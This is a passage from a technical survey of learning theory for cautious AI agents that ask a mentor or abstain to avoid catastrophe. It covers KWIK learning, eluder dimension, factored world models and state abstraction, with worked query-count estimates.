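The bound grows much more slowly with the richness of the class. It is proportional to d, which for a finite class is at most log₂ of the number of policies. Doubling the description length of the policies therefore at most doubles this part of the bound, but squares the number of questions that enumeration may require.

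Computation is another obstacle because the learner must keep a weight for every policy on its list. With smoothed inputs in one dimension, a billion steps and d = 10, the list can contain up to about 10⁷⁶ policies. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a faster algorithm exists.

### A single feature with explicit numbers

For rules that depend on a single feature, Plaut and colleagues give another algorithm that works even if the adversary chooses every input freely. The learner divides the line into buckets of width 1/g, where the designer chooses g. It asks the mentor about the first input in each bucket and repeats the mentor's action for later inputs in that bucket. After T/g inputs have fallen in a bucket, the learner splits it in half, and it asks again if an input falls in a half without a recorded answer.

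Suppose the mentor's actions divide the line into at most K segments, with the same action throughout each segment. The learner then asks at most (diam + 4) · g questions, and the added risk is at most 2LKT/g².

A danger level between 0 and 1 divides the line into two segments. With L = 1, a billion patients and g = 1 million, the learner asks at most 5 million questions and adds at most 0.4% to the risk of a catastrophe over the whole run. Answering 5 million questions would take a mentor 46 days. The learner makes mistakes only in buckets that contain the danger level, and local generalization guarantees that each mistake adds little risk. Without local generalization, a learner that must never be wrong could have to ask about all one billion patients.

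The result shows that some classes with infinite Littlestone dimension are learnable in this way even without smoothing. Plaut and colleagues don't know whether this is true of every class with finite VC dimension.

### Exceptions that are both narrow and deadly

Without local generalization, one wrong action could be fatal even in a case that closely resembles earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues prove that in that case, a learner that asks for help in a vanishing share of steps can't avoid every mistake, even if the inputs are uniformly random and the class has a low VC dimension.

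The example is the class of intervals, which has VC dimension 2. The mentor takes one action inside a certain interval and another action everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's choice is catastrophic. The proof again divides the range from 0 to 1 into many sections and picks one at random as the mentor's interval. With the numbers from the earlier example, there are 10 million sections, so 100,000 questions give the learner at most a 1% chance of finding the right one. But about 100 of the billion inputs fall in it, so the learner is almost certain to make a mistake.

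This is the contaminated batch problem with randomly arriving inputs. The exception is too rare to find with few questions but common enough to come up during the run. The star number determines how much random arrival helps. It is 2 for danger levels but infinite for intervals, because a narrow enough interval can contain any one input from a set and exclude the others.

Local generalization solves this problem by limiting the harm that a narrow exception can do. If the learner takes the same action inside an interval of width v as is correct outside it, this adds at most Lv/2 to the risk. The learner can therefore ignore the countless hypotheses with a single tiny exception. However, local generalization is an assumption about the world, and it may be false. If a contaminated batch of medicine looks just like the safe ones, the learner may release it without asking.

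### Environments with irreversible changes

So far, the learner and the mentor have faced the same inputs. In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantees to environments with traps, where the learner's actions determine which states it reaches.

To do this, they start with a standard algorithm that receives the mentor's action after every step, and show that it still works if it receives this action only in randomly chosen steps. They then add the distance check so that the algorithm avoids catastrophe. Finally, they show that any algorithm with this guarantee also earns high reward in an irreversible environment, without further changes.

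The last step works because local generalization now applies to where actions lead, so an action borrowed from a similar state leads to each possible next state with almost the same probability as the mentor's action would. If the guarantee limits the learner's total departure from the mentor over the run to R, the learner loses at most (T + 1)R in reward, since each step gives a reward of at most 1.

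In the version that Plaut and colleagues published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, the number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), more slowly than in the original paper. Again ignoring the other factors, the share of steps with a query over a billion steps is 0.6% for one dimension, 39% for ten and 99% for 1,000. The share falls to 1% after 10⁸ steps with one dimension and 10⁴⁴ with ten. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

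In a very rich class, where each policy has a description of a billion bits, d can be as high as a billion. With one input dimension, L = 1 and constants left out, the query bound is then vacuous until about 10¹⁴ steps, and the bound on the added risk of catastrophe stays above 100% until about 10⁴³ steps. The limit for a learner that must never be wrong was about 10^(300 million) questions, so these bounds grow far more slowly with description length, but the safety guarantee still takes an impractical number of steps.

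Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use because it has to measure distances perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They expect that an initial dataset could reduce the number of questions considerably, because the mentor would only have to cover the parts of the space that the data leave out.

### Caution without a mentor

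Plaut and Sarah Liaw also study a learner that has no mentor. At each step it can abstain, which gives zero reward and no information, or follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy is known to work at one familiar point, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

If every input in a run of T steps lies at distance T from the familiar point, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret approaches zero. Following the policy even once might lose about LT, but the policy might instead earn 1 in every step, so a learner that always abstains could miss out on T. Caution works when the inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The proposed algorithm tries the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar point and abstains wherever it has enough evidence of harm. Its average regret then approaches zero, but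 the bound still grows exponentially with n. This learner never asks a mentor for help, but it has to discover harmful regions by taking limited losses there.

### Ordinary inputs from a known distribution

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* studies a learner that can abstain when an adversary inserts inputs into a random stream. It gives the example of a self-driving car that hands control to the driver in weather it was not trained for. As before, abstaining on the inserted inputs is not penalized. If the learner knows how the ordinary inputs are distributed, the limits don't depend on the number of features, n.

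The algorithm in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* tracks a number, called a potential, that measures how much the surviving hypotheses can still disagree about ordinary inputs. For danger levels between 0 and 1 and uniformly distributed patients, the potential is 1 + βv, where v is the width of the interval that still contains the danger level. The designer sets β, for example to a million.

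For each patient, the learner calculates what the potential would be after either answer. If both would remain large, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that leaves the larger potential, so a mistake lowers the potential by at least a quarter. The potential starts at about a million and never falls below 1, so the learner can make at most 48 mistakes.

The adversary can still keep presenting the midpoint of the interval, but after 20 halvings the interval is only about a millionth wide. Ordinary patients almost never fall in it, so the learner can abstain there and still make predictions for nearly all of them. For richer classes, the potential also includes the chance that the surviving hypotheses can still label a random group of inputs in every possible way. Combining groups of all sizes in one potential reduced the limit on mistakes from order d² log T in the earlier paper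 to order d log T.

A narrow region of disagreement is harmless here because ordinary inputs rarely fall in it, whereas under local generalization it is harmless because mistakes there do little harm. The harm from the 48 mistakes has no such limit, and the adversary can choose where they happen. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs* gives a fitting application, a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work early, wasting only some computation if the guess is wrong.

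A learner that doesn't know the distribution faces the harsher trade-off between mistakes and abstentions described earlier, but even then the number of features doesn't have to appear in an exponent. For linear rules with p features and an adversary that reacts to the learner, the limits on mistakes and counted abstentions in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs* contain the factor p⁵ log⁵ T. With ten features and a billion steps, this factor is about 4 × 10¹¹, which is more than the number of steps, so the limits guarantee nothing. They become informative after a few trillion steps, whereas the distance-based learner needs 10⁴⁴ steps before it asks for help in only 1% of them.

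## Models with few parameters or separable parts

The distance-based learner needs so many recorded cases because each answer applies only to similar cases. A learner that knows the general form of the true rule can also apply an answer to very different cases, so it may need few questions even if its hypothesis class is infinite.

### One question for each unknown weight

Li and colleagues begin with an agent that repeatedly travels across a network of roads. Three numbers describe each road, and the cost of using the road is a weighted sum of them. The agent knows these numbers but not the three weights. The weights can be any real numbers, so there are infinitely many hypotheses.

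On its first trip, the agent finds that a road with the description (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with the description (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A road with the description (0, 1, 1) must then cost 2, because its description is the first minus the second. The cost of a road with the description (0, 0, 1) is still unknown, because the weights (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) both fit the two known costs but give this road costs of 0 and 2. A KWIK learner therefore has to ask, and the answer determines all three weights. An agent that adopted some weights that fit, such as (1, 1, 1), would overestimate the cost of the cheapest route and might never try it.

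When the model has d weights, the learner predicts if the new road's description is a linear combination of earlier ones, and asks otherwise. Each question therefore adds a description linearly independent of the earlier ones. At most d descriptions can be linearly independent, so d questions are enough, whatever order the roads appear in.

Some nonlinear rules take just as few questions to learn. Suppose the learner has to predict how far each point on a map is from a hidden location. The mentor's first answer places the location on a circle, the second leaves at most two candidates, and the third identifies the location if the three points asked about aren't in a line.

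These results depend on the mentor answering with an exact number. If the mentor says only whether a weighted sum is above some limit, the number of questions can be unlimited, as it can be when a danger level may be any number between 0 and 1.

Noise also makes a large difference because the learner must then estimate the weights from many observations. It abstains when too few of them bear on the current input. Li and colleagues report a limit of order d³/ε⁴ with noise, where ε is the permitted error. The table uses ε = 0.1 and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

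| Unknown weights (d) | Questions without noise | Questions with noise | Time to answer the noisy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 270,000 | 2.5 days |
| 40 | 40 | 640 million | 16 years |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 10³¹ | 2.5 × 10²³ years |

A staff of 100 could answer enough questions for a linear model with a billion weights if their answers were exact. With noisy answers, the limit on the number of questions is too high to be informative for any system that could exist, although a better algorithm might lower it.

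### Adding limits while multiplying hypotheses

Li and colleagues also build learners for richer classes out of simpler ones. Suppose the true rule belongs to one of k classes, the learner doesn't know which, and it has a KWIK learner for each class with limits B₁ to Bₖ. The union algorithm runs all k learners and asks the mentor if any of them abstains or if their predictions differ. Each question either uses up part of one learner's limit or exposes a learner that is wrong, which the algorithm then drops. The total is at most

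(k − 1) + B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₖ.

(The published statement of the rule has 1 − k instead, but the proof gives k − 1.)

In one example, the rule is either the distance from an unknown point on a line or a straight-line formula, y = mx + b. Each class on its own needs two questions. The mentor gives the value 2 for the input 2 and the value 4 for the input 8. The only rules that fit are the distance from 4 and the formula y = x/3 + 4/3. For the input 1, these rules predict 3 and 5/3, respectively, so the algorithm asks a third question, and the answer eliminates one of them. The general limit for this example is five questions.

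The limits also add when a rule consists of separate parts, each with its own inputs and outputs, and the mentor's answer covers every part. The numbers of hypotheses for the parts multiply, so a huge class can have a small limit.

A lock with 12 tumblers, each with three positions of which one is right, has 3¹², or 531,441, possible combinations, the same as the number of policies in the imitator's restaurant test. The mentor looks at a setting of the lock and marks each tumbler right or wrong. The learner asks about a setting only if the surviving combinations disagree about whether at least one of its tumblers is right, so each answer rules out at least one position of that tumbler. Each tumbler can lose only two positions, so 24 questions are enough. The first answer rules out at least one position of every tumbler, which reduces this bound to 13.

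The learner doesn't need a special algorithm for this, because it asks the same questions if it simply enumerates all 531,441 combinations. The general limit is as high as 531,440 questions only because it doesn't account for how much each answer rules out.

But suppose the mentor says only whether the lock would open. The combinations are then like the contaminated batches, and the learner may need all 531,440 questions. Answering them would take a mentor almost five days, whereas answering 24 takes 19 seconds. The hypotheses and the settings are the same in both cases, so a class that separates into parts needs few questions only if the answers separate too.

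### World models in which each variable depends on a few others

A model of an environment often has to predict many variables. In a factored model, each variable's next value depends only on the action and the current values of a few variables, called its parents.

*The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009) uses the example of eight computers connected in a ring. In each step, an administrator can reboot one machine or do nothing. A running machine fails with probability 5% if both its neighbors are running, and each failed neighbor adds 30 percentage points. Each machine therefore has three parents, itself and its two neighbors.

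A model that ignores this structure treats each of the 256 combinations of running and failed machines as a separate state. With nine actions, it needs 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 probabilities. The factored model needs 576, one for each combination of a machine, one of the eight possible conditions of its parents, and an action. With 40 machines, the first model needs about 5 × 10²⁵ probabilities and the factored model needs 13,120. Diuk, Littman and Strehl note in *Efficient exploration and learning of structure in factored-state MDPs* that the size of the factored model's tables can be exponentially smaller than the number of states.

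A KWIK learner can treat each probability as a separate biased coin and add up the limits on how many observations each one needs. To learn all 576 to within 0.1, with a 5% chance of any failure, it needs at most about 290,000 observations, or 64 hours at 0.8 seconds each. By the same calculation, learning the unfactored model takes at most about 500 million observations, or almost 13 years. In this line of research, the agent usually makes the observations itself by trying actions whose effects it doesn't know. A cautious agent would have to let the mentor act instead, so each observation would become a query.

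The calculation assumes that the learner knows the parents of every variable. Strehl, Diuk and Littman (2007) showed in *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs* how to learn the parents while learning the model. Diuk, Li and Leffler improved on this by treating each of the k possible sets of parents as a weather forecaster and applying the KWIK method for choosing among experts when answers are noisy. This again takes on the order of (k/ε²) ln(k/δ) questions, plus those the forecasters need for their own learning. The earlier method needed k² in place of k.

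If each of n variables has D parents, k is the number of ways to choose D variables out of n. The table gives the order of magnitude for one variable and one action, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Variables (n) | Parents (D) | Possible sets of parents (k) | Questions to find the right set | Time to answer them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 56 | 39,000 | 9 hours |
| 40 | 3 | 9,880 | 12 million | 112 days |
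| 1,000 | 3 | 166 million | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 9,200 years |
| 40 | 10 | 848 million | 2 × 10¹² | 51,000 years |

Diuk and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better for k arbitrary forecasters, since an adversary can arrange the cases so that the learner must eliminate the wrong ones one at a time. Sets of parents are a special kind of forecaster, so this lower bound may not apply to them. The designer also has to know D in advance. If some variable has more parents than the designer allowed for, the true model isn't in the class.

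### The eluder dimension

Linear rules, locks and factored models all need few questions because earlier answers soon settle the later cases. The eluder dimension measures this for any class F of rules with numerical outputs. For a true rule f* and a scale ε, it is the length of the longest sequence of inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₘ such that for every xᵢ some rule fᵢ in F satisfies both

|fᵢ(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| > ε and Σ (fᵢ(xⱼ) − f*(xⱼ))² ≤ ε²,

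where the sum runs over the earlier inputs, j < i. In other words, fᵢ has nearly matched the truth so far and departs from it now. The full definition takes the largest value over all scales of at least ε and over all possible true rules.

For yes-or-no rules without noise, fᵢ has to match the truth exactly on the earlier inputs, so the sequence consists of inputs on which a learner allowed no mistakes has to ask. The eluder dimension therefore equals the extended Littlestone dimension with no mistakes allowed, which is the KWIK dimension.

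For linear rules with d bounded weights, the eluder dimension is of order d log(1/ε). *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) extends this to rules that predict several numbers at once, where the dimension grows roughly with the number of inputs times the number of outputs.

Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, asked whether only essentially linear classes have a small eluder dimension. Their counterexample amounts to a panel of 40 switches and a lamp that lights up when an odd number of certain switches are on. The learner doesn't know which switches count, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible rules. If it knows whether the lamp lights up for two settings, it can work out the answer for the setting in which only the switches that differ between them are on. After at most 40 questions, it can work out the answer for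 every setting. By contrast, learning a rule that opens a valve for only one of 2⁴⁰ states can take 1.1 trillion questions.

A weighted sum passed through an increasing function would need at least about a million features to express the lamp rules. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from this that limits based on the eluder dimension are far more powerful than those for linear models.

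*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* also identifies two structures that make the number of questions large for yes-or-no rules. A class with a very large eluder dimension contains either a long list of single exceptions, like the contaminated batches, or a long series of thresholds, like the danger levels. The proof takes a long sequence from the definition and colors each pair of positions, an earlier i and a later j. The pair is red if fᵢ matches the truth on xⱼ and blue if it doesn't. By Ramsey's theorem, any long enough sequence contains a sizable group of positions whose pairs are all the same color. An all-red group is a list of single exceptions, and an all-blue group is a series of thresholds. The group can be much smaller than the sequence, since its size may grow only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

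### Questions to an expert who is sometimes unsure

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) uses the eluder dimension to bound how often an imitation learner queries an expert whose answers are noisy. In each round, the learner considers all rules that fit the earlier answers about as well as its current rule. It asks the expert if any of these rules could change its choice of action. Otherwise it acts without asking and gets no feedback.

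The difficulty of a case depends on the expert's margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the expert's most likely and second most likely answers. If the margin is always above ε, the number of queries is at most of order

E · R/ε²,

where E is the eluder dimension and R is a measure of how hard it is to predict the expert's answers on average. For a finite class, R is about the logarithm of the number of rules. The learner may also make about R/ε more errors than the expert's best policy would. Cases with smaller margins add to both limits.

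For a linear class with 40 weights, both E and R are about 40, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a margin of 0.2, the limits are on the order of 40,000 queries (nine hours) and 200 extra errors. The query limit is much lower than the KWIK limit for noisy linear rules, partly because some errors are permitted.

Sekhari and colleagues also prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Their lower bound uses the star number, which counts single exceptions but not thresholds, so it can be far below the eluder dimension. They construct a class of √T rules for a run of T rounds. Any learner that makes fewer than √T queries then makes at least √T extra errors on some problem. Over a million rounds, the class has only 1,000 rules, but the learner must make either at least 1,000 queries or, on some problem, at least 1,000 extra errors.

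In the full imitation problem, where the learner's actions determine which situations it meets, the limit on queries counts the expert's unsure moments only along the path that the expert's best policy would take. A human driver may be unsure what to do in a skid, but this doesn't matter if good driving avoids skids. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that a learner that can't ask questions and only receives recordings of a noisy expert can need a number of recordings that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

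### A single artificial neuron

These results don't extend to neural networks, because even one artificial neuron can have an enormous eluder dimension. The usual kind of neuron, a ReLU, adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

The proof in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* uses inputs on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions. With suitable weights, the neuron's output is zero everywhere except on a small cap around one point. One can choose many such points so that no cap contains the center of another. If the true output is always zero, asking about the center of one cap rules out the neuron that responds there but none of those that respond at the other centers, so the centers are another list of single exceptions.

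The number of caps that fit grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. If the response at the center of each cap is 0.1, at least 5^(d/2) of them fit, which is 3,125 for 10 inputs and about 95 trillion for 40. To tell an output of 0 from one of 0.1, a learner may have to ask about every center, and with 40 inputs a mentor would need 2.4 million years to answer. The neuron has only 41 parameters, so having few parameters doesn't guarantee that a model can be learned with few questions. A linear rule with the same inputs needs 40 questions.

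The flat region at zero causes the exponential growth. If the output always rose at a minimum rate with the weighted sum, the eluder dimension would again be roughly proportional to d. But a two-layer network of "leaky" neurons, which have no flat region, can reproduce a ReLU, as Dong, Yang and Ma point out in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which also independently proves the exponential growth.

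They also prove that any algorithm may need exponentially many trials to find the input with the highest output, so the difficulty isn't just a result of measuring it with the eluder dimension. In another of their results, the learner's class contains two-layer networks even though the true rule is linear. A standard learner that always tries the most promising action still needs exponentially many trials, because it has to rule out complicated networks that aren't needed to describe the rule, and each trial rules out only a tiny part of the class.

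Dong and colleagues get practical rates for networks by settling for an action that no small change would improve. Their algorithm's limit depends on a measure of average prediction error that stays moderate for networks. However, the algorithm learns by trying actions, and the average error can be small even if the network is badly wrong in a rare, dangerous case.

### Demonstrations in place of answers

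A mentor who can show the learner how to succeed may spare the learner the long search for a single exception. *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) studies a learner that attempts a task in separate episodes. After an episode, a mentor who would have done better can demonstrate the task from the same starting point. The learner sees the mentor's actions and their results.

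One of their examples is a combination lock. A KWIK learner may have to try exponentially many combinations, but a single demonstration reveals one that works. The learner at first assumes that every tumbler matters, and later demonstrations with any irrelevant tumblers in other positions correct this. With n tumblers, it needs at most n demonstrations.

The same holds for any environment that can be learned with few mistakes. Walsh and colleagues' learner plans with its current model, even where the model may be wrong. One of three things then happens in each episode:

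- The learner reaches a situation that its model predicts wrongly, and corrects the model.
- It does about as well as the teacher.
- It does worse, and the teacher's demonstration passes through a situation that the model predicts wrongly.

The first and third can happen only as often as the model can make mistakes, so the number of useful demonstrations follows the mistake bound, which can be exponentially smaller than the KWIK bound.

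In return, the learner loses the KWIK guarantee that every prediction is accurate. It never says "I don't know", so it can act on a false prediction without warning. The theorem guarantees only that there will be few episodes in which the learner does noticeably worse than the teacher. The teacher helps only after a failure, which is too late if the failure is catastrophic, and has to watch or check every episode to know when a demonstration is needed. In one version, the learner is pessimistic about which actions will work, so many of its mistakes are needless refusals. But when it sees no way to reach its goal, it requests a demonstration by acting at random until the episode ends. Where random actions are dangerous, as in a chemical plant, it would need a different signal.

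In a simulated taxi task on a 5-by-5 grid, the learner received only four to seven demonstrations per run and reached optimal behavior sooner than a KWIK-based learner without a teacher. Walsh and colleagues also built a version with a Lego robot. They told the robot which conditions it might meet, and it had to learn what its actions did in each. Increasing the number of conditions from 6 to 60 only doubled the demonstrations it needed, from 5 to 10, while the steps of experience rose from 159 to 516.

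In *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets*, Amortila, Jiang and colleagues (2022) reduce the expert's work even further. They assume that the expert's expected long-term reward from each state is a weighted sum of d known features. The learner guesses the most optimistic weights that fit the expert's past answers and acts on them. It asks the expert only when it reaches a state where no action is consistent with its guess. Each answer rules out the current guess and adds an independent equation for the weights, so about d questions are enough, however long the task is.

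The learner makes up for this by exploring on its own, and it must be able to return to the previous state after trying an action, which a surgical robot can't do after making a cut. With 40 features, 10 actions, tasks of 100 steps and a permitted loss of 0.1, the expert would answer about 40 questions, but the upper limit on the learner's own trials is on the order of 10¹⁸, even with the most favorable scaling of the weights.

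### How far real environments separate

The evidence that environments factor comes mostly from small problems that researchers designed. Besides the ring of eight machines, Diuk and colleagues tested their method on a simulated stock market with three sectors and two stocks in each. In the simulation, the learner that had to find the parents did about as well as one that knew them from the start. This shows that the method works when a simple structure exists, but it doesn't show that real markets have one.

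The physical examples are somewhat more encouraging. A machine in the ring affects only its neighbors in a single step, and many physical influences are similarly local. Diuk and colleagues apply their method to a robot that must learn which of its sensors predicts how the ground affects its movement. The number of candidates can be about as small as the number of sensors.

However, locality depends on the length of a step. After two steps, a machine's condition can depend on five machines, and after four steps on all eight. A learner can avoid these larger sets of parents by predicting one short step at a time, but its errors may then build up over a long forecast.

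Social dynamics are likely to be harder. A person's next decision can depend on something they read years ago or on a conversation the learner never observed. A model with three parents per variable would leave out many such influences, and allowing ten would enormously increase the number of possible structures.

If a factored model is only approximately right, the standard KWIK guarantees no longer apply, because the true model is outside the hypothesis class. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, extend the framework to allow for approximation error. An efficient learner of approximate models still leads to an efficient agent, but they find that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

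## Coarser models that leave out what does not bear on harm

A factored model still has to predict every variable, but a learner that only asks its mentor whether an action would cause harm can ignore any variable that never affects the answer.

Suppose a delivery robot starts work in a hospital without knowing 40 yes-or-no facts about the building, such as whether a certain lift works, whether a storeroom contains oxygen cylinders and whether the canteen is open. The building could be in any of 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, conditions. Before carrying out a plan, the robot can ask the mentor whether it would hurt anybody. If each condition counts as a separate hypothesis, a robot that must never be wrong could need up to about 1.1 trillion questions, which would take 28,000 years at 0.8 seconds each.

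Suppose that only five of the facts affect whether a plan is harmful, and the robot knows which five. Two hypotheses that agree on these facts give the same answer about every plan, so the robot can merge them, which is the simplest form of abstraction. This leaves 32 groups of 2³⁵ hypotheses each, and 31 questions are enough. The mentor can answer them in 25 seconds.

As with the 12-tumbler lock, an enumeration learner would ask the same questions with or without merging, which only lowers the proved limit and saves memory. Merging matters more for Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian imitator, because a group's prior weight is the sum of its members' weights. The weight of the truth rises from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 1/32, so the designer can set a much less cautious threshold. With two possible actions and a 1% chance of losing the truth, the number of steps before the imitator's bound becomes informative falls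 from about 7 × 10⁵⁵ to about 5 × 10¹³, which is still 1.6 million years at one step per second.

### Not knowing which facts matter

There are 658,008 ways to choose five facts out of 40. If the robot doesn't know which five matter, up to 658,008 × 32, or about 21 million, groups remain. This assumes the robot could judge any plan once it knew the right five facts and their values. The table gives the limits for other numbers of relevant facts.

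| Relevant facts out of 40 | Questions if the robot knows which, at most | Questions if it doesn't, at most | Time to answer the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 79 | 1 minute |
| 3 | 7 | 79,039 | 18 hours |
| 5 | 31 | 21 million | 195 days |
| 10 | 1,023 | 868 billion | 22,000 years |

If ten facts are relevant and the robot doesn't know which, the limit is almost as high as the original 1.1 trillion. When five facts are relevant, a mentor who names them gives the robot only about 19 bits of information but lowers the limit from 21 million questions to 31. Telling the robot what matters could therefore be a much better use of the mentor's time than judging plans one by one, as long as the mentor doesn't forget a relevant fact.

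Merging also doesn't help with exceptions that concern harm itself, because the robot can't merge two hypotheses that disagree about even one plan.

### Summarizing a whole history in one state

In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, Hutter (2014) proves that every environment has a small abstraction. The environment's next response may depend on the entire history of what the agent has observed and done. No history repeats, so an agent can't learn by counting what usually follows one. Hutter therefore uses a map that assigns each history to one of finitely many states.

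The map works as follows:

1. For each history and each possible action, take the highest long-term reward that the agent can expect after that action.
2. Round these values to a grid.
3. Put all histories with the same rounded values in the same state.

The agent then pretends that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and calculates the best policy for this simplified world. Hutter proves that the policy is nearly optimal in the real environment even if the pretence is false. The number of states is at most

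(3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))^|A|,

where ε′ is the permitted loss of long-term reward, γ is the discount factor and |A| is the number of actions. The complexity of the environment doesn't appear in the formula. With γ = 0.9, two actions and a permitted loss of 10% of the highest possible reward, 9 million states are enough, whether the environment is a board game or a city.

The bound grows exponentially with the number of actions. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (Majeed and Hutter, 2021) improves it with a different map, then reduces it further by replacing each choice among many actions with a series of yes-or-no choices. The table uses the same γ and permitted loss, and leaves out the constants in the two newer bounds.

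| Actions | Hutter's bound | Different map | Different map and yes-or-no choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 million | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 8 × 10¹³ | 64,000 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 6 × 10³⁴ | 10 million | 37,000 |

To construct Hutter's map, however, the designer has to know the best achievable reward after every action in every history. Anybody who knew that could pick the best action and wouldn't need an abstraction. Hutter raises this objection and answers that an agent could start with a rich class of candidate maps and learn which of them works. But in 2014 no algorithm had been proved to do this in the general case, and Majeed and Hutter treat learning the map as a separate problem. The agent would also have to learn the simplified world from experience. It can do this if it keeps trying every action in every state. A cautious agent can't do that, but Hutter says that weaker conditions suffice.

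Neither paper includes a mentor, so neither bounds the number of queries. If the designer already had the map, a learner could ask for the best action once in each state and reuse the answer. With two actions, this would take at most 9 million questions, or 83 days. If the designer instead had 1,000 candidate maps, and the mentor's answer depended only on the state under one of them, Li and colleagues' rule for combining learners would give a limit of about 9 billion questions, or 228 years. This limit depends on the richness of the class of maps but not on that of the world.

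Rounding can also hide a small risk. In the example with 9 million states, an action with a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending all future reward can look the same as a harmless one. A designer who wants to rule out smaller risks needs a finer grid and therefore more states.

It may seem enough to merge situations that call for the same action. Hutter gives a counterexample with two situations, in which an agent that cares only about its next reward can choose between actions α and β:

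| | Reward in situation 0 | Reward in situation 1 | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | always 0 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

Action α is better in both situations. But always taking α keeps the agent in situation 0, where it earns 1/6 per step, while always taking β earns 1/4 on average. An agent that can't tell the situations apart therefore prefers β. A mentor would recommend α in both situations, so a learner that copies the mentor's answers avoids this error.

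### When the coarse model is slightly wrong

Suppose the hospital robot's model leaves out a sixth fact, a locked fire door, that makes one plan dangerous. The true rule for harm is then not among the 32 groups, so realizability fails. If the robot has already settled on one group when this plan comes up, it may carry out the plan without asking. If it asks about the plan early, the mentor's answer can eliminate the group with the right values for the other five facts.

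A learner with limited abstentions can make more than one mistake for each such exception. Zhang and Chaudhuri found an infinite class with Littlestone dimension d for which l exceptions can force l + d mistakes.

Agnostic KWIK learning, which Szita and Szepesvári introduced, allows the best model in the class to be somewhat wrong. The learner then can't guarantee arbitrarily accurate predictions. Suppose the designer knows that the best of N models is never off by more than D, and the mentor gives exact numerical answers. A simple learner can keep every model that has been within D of all the answers so far. When a new case arrives, it does one of two things:

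- If the surviving predictions lie within 2D of one another, it predicts the midpoint. This is within D of the best model's prediction and therefore within 2D of the truth.
- Otherwise it asks. The answer can't be within D of both the highest and the lowest prediction, so at least one model drops out.

The learner still needs at most N − 1 questions, but its error can be twice that of the best model. It also needs to know D, which must hold for every case that might arise. If the models output only 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless", a single exception makes D equal to 1 and the guarantee worthless.

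Szita and Szepesvári found that learning can become much slower in this setting, even for a model with one unknown weight. Suppose the cost of a road is its length times an unknown price per kilometre. If this is exactly true, the learner can work out the price from one answer. Now suppose the true cost can differ from the formula by up to 1, and the learner's predictions may be off by at most 2.1. An answer about a short road then leaves the price uncertain, and the resulting error in the estimated cost can be larger for a longer road. If the roads range from 1 to 100 kilometres and each is just over 10% longer than the one before, the learner may have to ask about all 49 of them.

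Related work makes similarly strong assumptions. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) studies a learner that predicts probabilities and requests labels. One of its guarantees requires some model in the class to be within the target accuracy on every possible input. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that one candidate model is more accurate than the others by a fixed margin in every state and for every action. With yes-or-no predictions, this second assumption amounts to realizability, because a wrong answer is already the largest possible error and no rival can do worse.

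*Learning When to Stop* (2026) considers an imitator that stops when it is unsure, and uses a more forgiving measure. A policy's error is the probability that it departs from the expert at any time during a run, in training or under the new conditions, whichever is higher. A policy that departs from the expert in 1% of training runs and 3% of runs under the new conditions has an error of 3%. The guarantee weakens gradually as the error of the best policy in the class grows. How much an exception matters therefore depends on how often it comes up, but the designer can't measure the error under the new conditions before the conditions change.

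Another way to simplify is to model only good behavior and not the environment. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* notes that the best policy may have a short description even when the world is very complex. But an expert can be of little help if its behavior is outside the class of policies. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) considers it unreasonable to assume that a class of neural networks contains the behavior of human annotators. If the class contains the expert's policy, a few queries to the expert are enough to make the amount of data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of policies. Otherwise, the learner may need about as many queries as the class's spanning capacity, which is roughly the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies can reach at the same step. If a task has 40 steps with two actions each, and the class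 contains a policy for every sequence of actions, the spanning capacity is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, while the natural logarithm of the number of policies is only about 28.

### Hypotheses that leave some outcomes open

A coarse model can be exactly true if it implies nothing about what it leaves out. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of a car whose driver is unpredictable. Physics and the car's design limit how far the car can move in the next second, but they don't determine whether the driver will press the pedal. Each hypothesis therefore assigns a set of possible outcomes to every situation and is true if the actual outcome is always in that set.

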